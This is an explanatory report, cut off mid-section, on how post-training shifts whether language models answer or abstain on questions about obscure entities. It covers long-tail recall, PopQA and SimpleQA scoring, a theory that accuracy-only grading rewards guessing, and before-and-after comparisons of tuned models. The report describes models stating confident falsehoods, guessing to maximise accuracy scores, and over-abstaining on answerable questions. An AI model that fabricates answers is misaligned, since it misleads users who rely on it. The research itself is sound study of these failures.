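# How post-training changes whether language models answer or abstain on questions about obscure entities

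## Obscure entities, abstention and the stages of training

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. The models behind chatbots then go through post-training, in which developers use example answers, ratings and rewards to shape how the models respond to people. Models learn most of what they can state about the world before this stage, but post-training largely determines what they do when they lack the knowledge to answer a question. They are most likely to lack it for obscure entities, which are real people, places, works and organisations that seldom appear in the training text.

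In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 where Josef Kittler, who wrote a thesis on pattern recognition, took his doctorate. They had instructed the model to say it was unsure whenever its confidence was low. GPT-4 answered the University of Surrey instead of abstaining, but the correct answer is the University of Cambridge.

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. A confident error is a wrong answer stated as fact when the model could have abstained, and it is one form of hallucination. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention more broadly as any refusal to answer, including a chatbot's refusal to help with a burglary. Such safety refusals are a different behaviour with a different cause, since the model may know the answer.

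### Why models recall obscure facts badly

People write a lot about a small number of things. When Sun and colleagues ranked the titles in the film database IMDb by users' votes, 767 titles accounted for a third of all votes and another 4,113 for the next third. The remaining 7.5 million titles received the last third. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a similar pattern in training text, where most of the knowledge appears infrequently.

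Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of relevant training documents. For each of a large set of trivia questions, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns), answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. The rare questions do not seem to be inherently harder, since human annotators with the relevant text in front of them did best on those. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those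 questions fell markedly where many documents had been removed. Where only a few had existed, both versions did badly, so the experiment supports a causal link mainly for facts that appear in many documents.

Models' failure to store rare facts now seems to explain only part of such results, though for some years researchers took it to be the whole explanation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and looked at whether it could supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do so for 95–98% of the facts, but they failed on roughly a quarter to a third when asked ordinary questions about the same facts with no room to reason first.

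Popularity had little effect on storage but a large effect on recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly produce 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. When models built to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly.

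Every fact in that test has a supporting Wikipedia page, but many facts are much more obscure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size across 93 openly released models. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one verifiable detail of that person's work. Facts that obscure may be missing from the model. Knowledge of less obscure facts comes in degrees, and whether a model "knows" one can depend on the direction in which the question is asked and on whether the model may reason first.

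### How studies measure obscurity

Most studies use proxies for how often an entity appears in training text, because many developers keep that text private and counting mentions is laborious even when it is published. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views as an easily obtained proxy for how often the web discusses an entity. Sun and colleagues used views or votes where these existed and otherwise counted the facts or authored works that a database links to the entity. The choice of proxy affects how many entities count as obscure. Votes put 99.9% of film titles in the tail, the least popular of the study's three bands, while linked facts put about 83% of the entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, in the same band.

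Some evidence suggests that the proxies rank entities similarly. In a pilot on Polish entities, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found page views interchangeable with the number of pages that Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, links to each entity.

However, all of these measure the entity rather than the fact the question is about. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of mentions of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. Page-view counts are misleading for questions on obscure facts about famous people.

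### Real, invented and unanswerable

An obscure real entity has true answers that somebody could look up. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) used lower-league Polish athletes, small villages and minor authors. A fabricated entity has no true answers because its name refers to nothing. The same study used invented names like "Roman Lewandowicz", which echoes the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Other questions have no answer even though everything they mention is real. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) lists several kinds, including questions that nobody has settled, questions that rest on a false statement and questions that leave out a necessary detail.

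Every model should abstain when asked about an invented name, or point out that it can find no such person. When the name is real but obscure, whether a model should answer depends on whether it has learned the fact. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would therefore score perfectly on a test made only of invented names. Such a test cannot detect over-abstention, which is abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly had it tried.

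Some studies use invented entities in place of obscure real ones. To pair questions inside and outside a model's knowledge, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. This gives a clean contrast for studying what happens inside the model, but it leaves out real novels that few people read, about which a model may know fragments. Other studies now test rare and invented names side by side.

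Some model replies are also hard to classify as answers or abstentions. One question in a widely used test asks for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a reply saying that no such player appears in the major databases and suggesting that he might have played at a lower level. The automatic grader was inconsistent across repeated runs about whether this counted as an attempt to answer.

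### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the model produced by the previous stage. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for the later stages, and *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from start to finish, follows the same order.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large corpus, and training scores each prediction against the token that actually came next. Some developers then add midtraining, a further round of training on selected text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

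Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce written replies to prompts, whether or not it had the facts to produce them. In preference tuning, people or a scoring model judge which of several responses is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a learned score, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of responses. Because the judgments are comparative, a response only has to be better than the alternative to be preferred.

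The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic check sets the reward. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that the reward stages for one small open model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, use mathematics problems and instruction-following tasks that a program can check. This data contains no questions about little-known people, so any change it causes in answers about them would be a side effect.

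Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" at any stage after pretraining, by using it as a target reply, a preferred response or a rewarded output. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found a good deal of work on the first two methods but none on abstention during pretraining.

### PopQA and SimpleQA

PopQA is one of two question sets that recur throughout the research. Mallen and colleagues built its about 14,000 questions by sampling facts from Wikidata across 16 types of relationship, such as a book's author or a film's director, and turning each fact into a question with a fixed template. They also recorded the page views of the entity each question asks about, so researchers can plot any behaviour against popularity. The original study scored only accuracy and counted a reply as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, so an abstention scored the same as an error.

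*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. To make the set hard, question writers could keep only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got wrong. SimpleQA does not record how popular its subjects are, and some questions ask for obscure facts about famous people, such as the date a Carrie Underwood album went gold.

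SimpleQA adds a third grade, "not attempted", to correct and incorrect. An automatic grader marks each reply, and Wei and colleagues report both the share correct overall and the share correct among attempts. The scheme is still in use, and the version in *Cortex* (2026) also grades replies too vague to make any factual claim as "not attempted".

Haas and colleagues later found that the original set drew heavily on certain sources, with 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. Wei and colleagues themselves estimated that around 3% of the original questions or reference answers were faulty.

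### Two models, 100 questions

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions about obscure real entities. Model A answers all of them. Model B answers 40 and abstains on the other 60, of which Model A gets 7 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 28 |
| Wrong | 65 | 12 |
| Abstained | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy (correct out of 100) | 35% | 28% |
| Attempt rate (answered out of 100) | 100% | 40% |
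| Error rate among attempts | 65% | 30% |
| Over-abstention (abstained on known questions) | 0% | 7 of 35, or 20% |

The attempt rate, which some papers call coverage, is the share of questions that a model answers, rightly or wrongly. Measuring over-abstention requires a list of questions that the model knows the answers to, and here the 35 questions that A answered correctly serve as that list for B. This makes most sense when A is B instructed to answer everything, or B before it was trained to abstain. If A is an unrelated model, B may never have learned the answers to the 7 questions.

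By abstaining, B gave up 7 correct answers and avoided 53 wrong ones. Accuracy alone still ranks A first, but SimpleQA's combined score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy among attempts, ranks B first, with 40 to A's 35. Real models have shown similar contrasts. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o left 1% of questions unattempted and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% unattempted and got 36.1% wrong.

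Wen and colleagues' formula for over-abstention divides by all the questions a human labelled answerable. Every question in the example has an answer, so their formula puts B's figure at 60%, three times as high, although B's behaviour is the same. Anyone comparing over-abstention across papers has to check which denominator each one used.

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the answer. If each of the 60 questions that B skipped had ten equally likely answers, blind guessing would get about 6 right, so nearly all of A's 7 correct answers could be luck. Guessing can also work on real question sets. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models could often infer a person's nationality from the name, or give the most common answer when few were possible (red, for a question about colour). If about 6 of A's 7 correct answers were lucky guesses, B's over-abstention shrinks to about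 1 question in 29.

Stricter tests of knowledge reduce the problem. Li asks for a verifiable detail about each researcher as well as their field, since a plausible field is easy to guess. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four versions of the question. Another check is to run the same test on invented people. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), invented researchers and founders scored 0.02 or less on a measure of recognition that credits only verified facts, which gives a baseline for the scores of real ones.

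But grading can also be too strict. Brzezinka graded the same answers about 42 famous Polish athletes twice, and an 11-billion-parameter model passed for 19 athletes under the strict standard and 33 under a more lenient one. Overly strict grading classifies some questions the model can answer as unknown, so abstaining on them looks like good judgement.

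## Theory: why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes a base model likely to state falsehoods about facts that its training text rarely mentions. They also argue that developers have too little reason to correct this, because most tests give wrong answers and abstentions the same score of zero. They published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which added experiments on commercial models.

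The claim about pretraining and the claim that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing are both theorems. The claim that such grading explains how post-trained models behave is empirical, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

The running example is the birthday of Kalai, one of the researchers. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

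A birthday is an arbitrary fact, since nothing else in a text lets a reader work it out. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, so a model that learns to predict text also learns to spell. To make the difference precise, Kalai and colleagues start from a task that looks easier than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns every statement a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements, the statement counts as judged valid, and otherwise as judged invalid. Their first theorem then links the model's performance as a judge to its performance as a writer:

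error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training data above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. The first is an error that the model rates above the cut-off. Each one adds at most 1/(2|E|) to the misjudgement rate, but the model generates it with probability at least 1/|E|, which gives the factor of 2. The second is a valid statement that the model rates below the cut-off. Such statements make up some share of the training data, and a calibrated model places about the same share of its own output below the cut-off. Valid statements there are individually too improbable to fill much of that share, so most of it must be errors. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model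 cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it misjudges about half the test statements and the bound on its error rate approaches 100%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* estimates how many birthdays are missing from the training text by adapting a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text contains ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one each about two other people. Two of the ten statements give a fact that appears exactly once, so the share of such statements, called the singleton rate, is 20%. Turing estimated the chance that the next statement is about something new as equal to this rate. In a much larger text with the same rate, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source would concern people whose birthday the text never gave. The full proof, in the paper's supplement, uses the fact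 that training cannot depend on an answer the text never contained. The proof can therefore pick each missing birthday at random after training has finished, so no training method can do better than chance on it.

The resulting bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ (seen-once share) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. Take a seen-once share of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples. The second term is then worth about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a perfectly calibrated model would err on at least 18% of birthday questions. With only 10,000 examples the third term is 90 points and the bound guarantees nothing.

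The bound uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, and doesn't imply that models get the seen-once facts wrong. The supplement describes a learner that memorises every birthday it sees, including those it sees once, and guesses only on the others. Its error rate is almost exactly the seen-once share, so the bound is about as tight as it could be.

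Several assumptions of the seen-once bound matter for obscure entities. It assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, whereas sets like PopQA deliberately include many subjects that the web seldom discusses. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the proportions differ. The bound also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is true of birthdays but less true of nationalities, since a name often reveals them. Finally, the bound concerns facts that are absent from the text. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored most of the Wikipedia facts they failed to recall, so the bound does not apply to those failures. Kalai and colleagues also point out that models often invent book and article references even though most publications appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network may be a worse store of titles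 than a database.

Adding abstentions to the training text does not remove the problem, because the theorem holds however many the text contains. A calibrated model reproduces abstentions about as often as they appear in the text, but they reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's.

A model can escape the bound if its δ is large. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and abstains on everything else never errs, but it is badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because its output looks nothing like the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training doesn't have to keep δ small. The preprint therefore says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and the theorem leaves open what a developer can achieve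 in post-training.

### A test with invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the seen-once relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, each on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the seen-once share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

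They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, which are small, older models, on invented biographies with seven attributes such as birth date and employer. Models trained on data with a lower seen-once share again made fewer false statements. The theory also implies that deliberate miscalibration can reduce errors, so they tried to miscalibrate the models by repeating a small part of the training data. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smaller T5 model's rate of false statements by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to today's chatbots, late repetition raised the rate, while repetition at the start cut it by 8–10%.

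The experiment is good evidence for the direction of the effect in a controlled setting, but weaker evidence for the bound itself, since Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied a lot between models and treated the inequality as a guide instead of checking it strictly. All the biographies were complete, so the experiment does not test the version of the theorem that allows abstentions. The published article (*PNAS*, February 2026) lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of two of the theory's authors.

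### Why abstaining never wins

Accuracy-only grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model answers, its expected score is the probability that the answer is right. There are finitely many plausible answers and at least one of them is correct, so the probabilities that the model gives them add up to at least 1. The most likely answer therefore has an expected score above zero, and abstaining is never the best choice.

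The proof holds for models of any size or design, including models with web search when the search leaves the answer uncertain. The gain from guessing can be tiny. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, blind guessing earns about 3 points and produces about 997 confident errors, but it still scores higher than abstaining every time.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

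p > L/(1 + L)

For blind guesses at birthdays, where p is 1/365, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. At larger penalties, a model should answer only when it is fairly confident. The penalty can also change how models rank. If a wrong answer loses L points, then in the earlier example of 100 questions, Model A, which never abstained, scores 35 − 65L, and the more cautious Model B scores 28 − 12L, so Model B ranks higher when L is above about 0.13.

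| Error penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 35 | 28 |
| 1 | 50% | −30 | 16 |
| 3 | 75% | −160 | −8 |
| 9 | 90% | −550 | −80 |

B scores higher than A once the penalty L exceeds 7/53, or about 0.13. This follows from applying the answering rule to the 60 questions that B skipped. A got 7 of them right, or about 12%, which matches the threshold at a penalty of 0.13. At a penalty of 3, B would score higher by abstaining on every question, because only 70% of its answers are right and the threshold is 75%.

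The rule is old. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to classify. Exam boards have used penalties too, including those behind earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams. A test can get the same effect by rewarding abstention with t = L/(1 + L) points and giving nothing for errors, since the two schemes differ only by a rescaling. Offering 0.75 points for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for this case, and the *Nature* version corrects it.)

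Penalizing wrong answers can also change how real models rank. Ravikumar re-scored Wei and colleagues' 2024 SimpleQA results for eight models. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy, with 38.2% correct, but sixth with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. That put it below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only 5.1% of questions correctly and left three quarters unattempted. With a two-point penalty, the two models that abstained most ranked first and second, and o1-preview, the most accurate, fell to fifth. All eight models scored below zero under both penalties, so a program that never answered would have scored higher.

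The ranking of models under a penalty therefore depends on L, which someone has to choose, so there is no single correct ranking to replace the ranking by accuracy. A model built for a penalty of 1 will abstain too often by the standard of a 0.1 penalty and answer too often by the standard of a penalty of 9.

### The ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests behind four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how many gave credit for abstaining. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are themselves tests. Together they cover ten benchmarks, and the preprint lists nine that give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

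The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An abstention might well get 3 or 4, so even here a flawed answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know". This is an inference from the grading instructions, and the researchers do not report testing how graders score the two kinds of reply.

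The review is convincing about these ten tests, but they are a small sample that the researchers chose for influence. HELM, for example, includes other tests in which "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer, and some newer leaderboards subtract points for errors. A bigger problem is that the ten tests contain hardly any questions about obscure entities, such as a minor Polish footballer. They mostly ask models to solve mathematics problems, repair software, reason over a story or answer graduate-level science questions. They can cause models to guess about obscure entities only if a habit learned on one kind of task spreads to another. Ravikumar cites one result of that kind, in which Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to invoke tools that did not exist. The theorem about grading does not establish whether habits spread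 between tasks in this way.

### Telling the model the price of an error

The researchers propose adding open rubrics to existing tests. An open rubric is a question that states how errors and abstentions will be scored, for instance that an abstention earns half a point. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. No fixed policy for when to guess is best under every penalty, but a model that adjusts to the stated penalty can in principle do best under all of them.

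Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on all of SimpleQA, once with no scoring rule in the prompt and once with a rubric that did not penalize errors.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told errors are free | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
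| o4-mini, told errors are free | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt states no scoring rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, though it makes more than three times as many errors. When the prompt says that errors carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini stops abstaining and becomes slightly more accurate than o4-mini. In this case, the original ranking reflected willingness to guess more than knowledge.

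GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered nearly 62 more questions in every hundred and got 5.8 more right. About 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being told to guess. By the definition that counts only known questions, its over-abstention rate was still about 27% (5.8 out of 21.8), although some of the extra correct answers must be lucky guesses. The size of these gaps varies between runs. An earlier comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), based on figures from the GPT-5 system card, gives GPT-5-mini 22% correct answers and 52% abstentions, and o4-mini 24% and 1%.

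The second experiment used larger models to test whether a developer who wants a high score would adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table shows the average score per question without and with this check. At penalty 1, the score is the share correct minus the share wrong.

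| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

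The check lowers every model's plain accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it, but it raises every model's score under open rubrics.

I put less weight on the third column of scores than the researchers do. When the rubric didn't penalize errors, they replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. The gain in that column shows that a stated rule lets a developer switch methods, but it isn't evidence for abstaining. The penalty accounts for most of the check's advantage in the other columns, since the check also wins at penalty 1 when nobody tells the model about the penalty.

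With open rubrics, Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 37% to 46% correct when told that errors carry no penalty, so by default it withholds about a fifth of the answers it can get right. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models score below zero without the check, although the prompt states the penalty. They abstain more as the penalty rises, but still answer so often that they would score higher by never answering. This suggests that they overestimate their own accuracy or do not act on their estimates, and a scoring rule alone fixes neither problem.

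In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt with stated payoffs on PopQA, whose questions are closer to the topic of obscure entities. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. It also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth. They then made the model guess on the questions where it had abstained, which shows how many correct answers it had withheld.

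GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when simply asked, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It kept 81% of the answers it could get right. A bare instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure cut the error rate to 22%, but GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of its correct answers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered almost nothing when given that instruction.

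When Zong and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately, the stated payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect. However, under those payoffs a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure, and on average only 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. Like the four larger models, it still answered too often for these payoffs.

### Do leaderboards cause the guessing?

The proof about grading describes what would maximise a test score, so it explains how chatbots behave only if developers optimise for those scores. Kalai and colleagues say developers do this throughout development, when they choose data, designs and training methods. They report no experiment testing this claim, and OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

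Ravikumar distinguishes several ways leaderboards could influence behaviour. If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's questions and uses the benchmark's scoring as the reward, the proof applies directly to training, because a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else never favours abstaining. If the benchmark only helps to choose which finished model to release, it can favour a candidate that guesses more, but it cannot create the tendency to guess. Companies also make product decisions that no leaderboard measures, such as how cautious a medical assistant should be.

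Outsiders can rarely tell how much each occurs. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that researchers have documented training on benchmark data among leading models, but that its extent is hard to verify because the companies keep their training data private. Even a weaker effect from selection could matter over many rounds of development if candidate models differ in how readily they guess and the developer keeps picking the most accurate one.

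GPT-5-mini is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument. OpenAI released a model that abstains on more than half of SimpleQA and scores below its predecessor on accuracy, when the main leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining. Ravikumar treats this sort of progress as the strongest objection to the view that benchmarks must change first, and notes that Anthropic and Google have also improved abstention through post-training.

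Ravikumar replies that such training helps where a model can recognise its own uncertainty, but probably not where it is confidently mistaken. Ravikumar presents this as a conjecture, and says a post-training method would refute it by bringing errors below 10% on a suitable abstention test without any change in scoring. I think the objection defeats the claim that any progress requires reform, but not the more modest claim that accuracy-only leaderboards make honest models look worse than they are and so discourage developers from releasing them.

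### What users want

A second doubt is that chatbot users may dislike frequent abstentions, even when the alternative is a guess. The answering rule can account for this with a penalty of a points per abstention, for the wasted time or annoyance. Answering is then worthwhile when p exceeds (L − a)/(1 + L). With an error penalty of 1 and an abstention penalty of 0.5, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. If a user dislikes "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero, and accuracy-only grading is right for that user.

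Few people would put birthdays, drug doses and quiz answers at the same point on that scale. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point, noting that inventing an acronym's expansion does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. But their experiments involve no users, so they provide no estimate of *a*. A company that feared losing customers would have a reason to prefer guessing even if every leaderboard changed its scoring.

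SimpleQA is hard by design, and everyday questions are easier, so the 63% abstention rate is not a forecast of ordinary use. In the PopQA trial, a model of the same name abstained on 3% of questions when simply asked for an answer.

Users also almost never state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues accept, and this seriously limits open rubrics. A model could adjust perfectly to every stated penalty, top a leaderboard built from open rubrics, and still guess at every obscure name when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. Developers would have to set that default separately. The researchers' partial answer is to keep some tests that state no rule, which they say have the advantage of resembling real use, and score them by the harm an error would do in context. They admit that such harm is hard to assess.

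The preprint acknowledges that its three categories of correct, wrong and abstained do not cover every real reply. A chatbot can also offer a guess and label it as one, leave out the doubtful detail, or ask which Juan Guzmán the user means. For a question about an obscure person, a labelled guess is often the most useful reply, since the user can check it.

The theory does not establish how much of a particular chatbot's guessing comes from its base model, from the example answers it learned to copy, from raters who preferred confident replies, or from rewards based on accuracy. Any of these could produce the same wrong birthday. Separating them requires asking the same model the same questions at successive stages of training.

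## Comparisons of the same models before and after post-training

Some developers of open models publish the base model alongside the post-trained one. A few also publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage. Anyone can ask every copy the same questions and see what each stage changed. Studies that do this seem to contradict each other, with some concluding that post-training makes models guess more and others that it makes them abstain more, even though two of the studies tested the same four checkpoints.

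### Two studies from 2024

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models do when they run out of facts. They gave open models the start of a list to continue, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five colours. They marked each item as correct, a repeat of an earlier item or a new falsehood.

Base models often repeated themselves. Their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions, repeated less and invented more. The shift was much clearer in the Llama and OLMo families than in Dolly, whose models had less tuning. The main exception was the largest tuned Llama 3 model, which often stopped early or changed the subject and so gave fewer items of every kind.

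A prompt that demands 25 answers leaves little room for abstention, so Ivgi and colleagues also tried encouraging it. They showed base models three example lists that ended when the facts ran out. The Llama base models then often changed the subject, while the others barely improved. The researchers told the tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, but nearly all of them produced more falsehoods than before. This is weak evidence that tuning itself made abstention harder, because the base models saw examples while the tuned models got an instruction. The questions also covered well-known topics. The researchers did ask for biographies of very obscure people, but used them to compare models of different sizes.

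In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions and reformatting information. They classified replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Tuned models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In a separate experiment, people checking the replies frequently missed errors on difficult questions.

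Avoidance in this study is broader than abstention. It includes explanations of why the model can't answer and any other text that doesn't answer, such as a base model continuing a question with another question. Some of the fall in avoidance probably comes from models learning to reply to questions at all.

The study by Zhou and colleagues can provide useful but partial evidence about human feedback. Just nine of its model pairs differ only in tuning, and six of those are BLOOM models, whose tuned versions learned from many example tasks without human feedback. The GPT models changed in several ways between releases, some of them undisclosed. The city questions come closest to testing obscure entities, because the study treated questions about less popular cities as harder.

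In both studies, base models mostly fail in ways a reader would notice, such as repetitive loops and irrelevant text, while tuned models fail by giving plausible wrong answers. Neither study shows a base model abstaining because it lacks the answer.

### Near-certain errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training is a main cause of models' high-confidence errors. They compared five base models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 7 to 14 billion parameters, with their tuned versions. They used 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts.

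Huang and colleagues count a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens is at least 0.95, however the answer is worded. This report calls such answers near-certain errors, to distinguish them from wrong answers that only sound sure. For a three-token answer, a mean of 0.95 gives the whole answer a probability of about 86%.

Each base model made between 38 and 104 near-certain errors, and each tuned model made between 560 and 2,061. The number of errors rose 10-fold to 35-fold, depending on the pair. Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 493 as falsehoods, such as naming Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*.

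The prompt asked the models to answer "with only the entity name". Abstaining would have broken that instruction, so the comparison cannot show whether tuning changed how often the models abstain. A base model with few near-certain errors still gave many wrong names, but with lower probabilities. A user reading the replies wouldn't see this difference, but software could use the probabilities to flag doubtful answers.

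To find out which stage was responsible, Huang and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints, which start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The first three numeric columns are shares of all questions or answers. The last column is the entropy of the first token, which falls as the model's probability concentrates on fewer possible first tokens.

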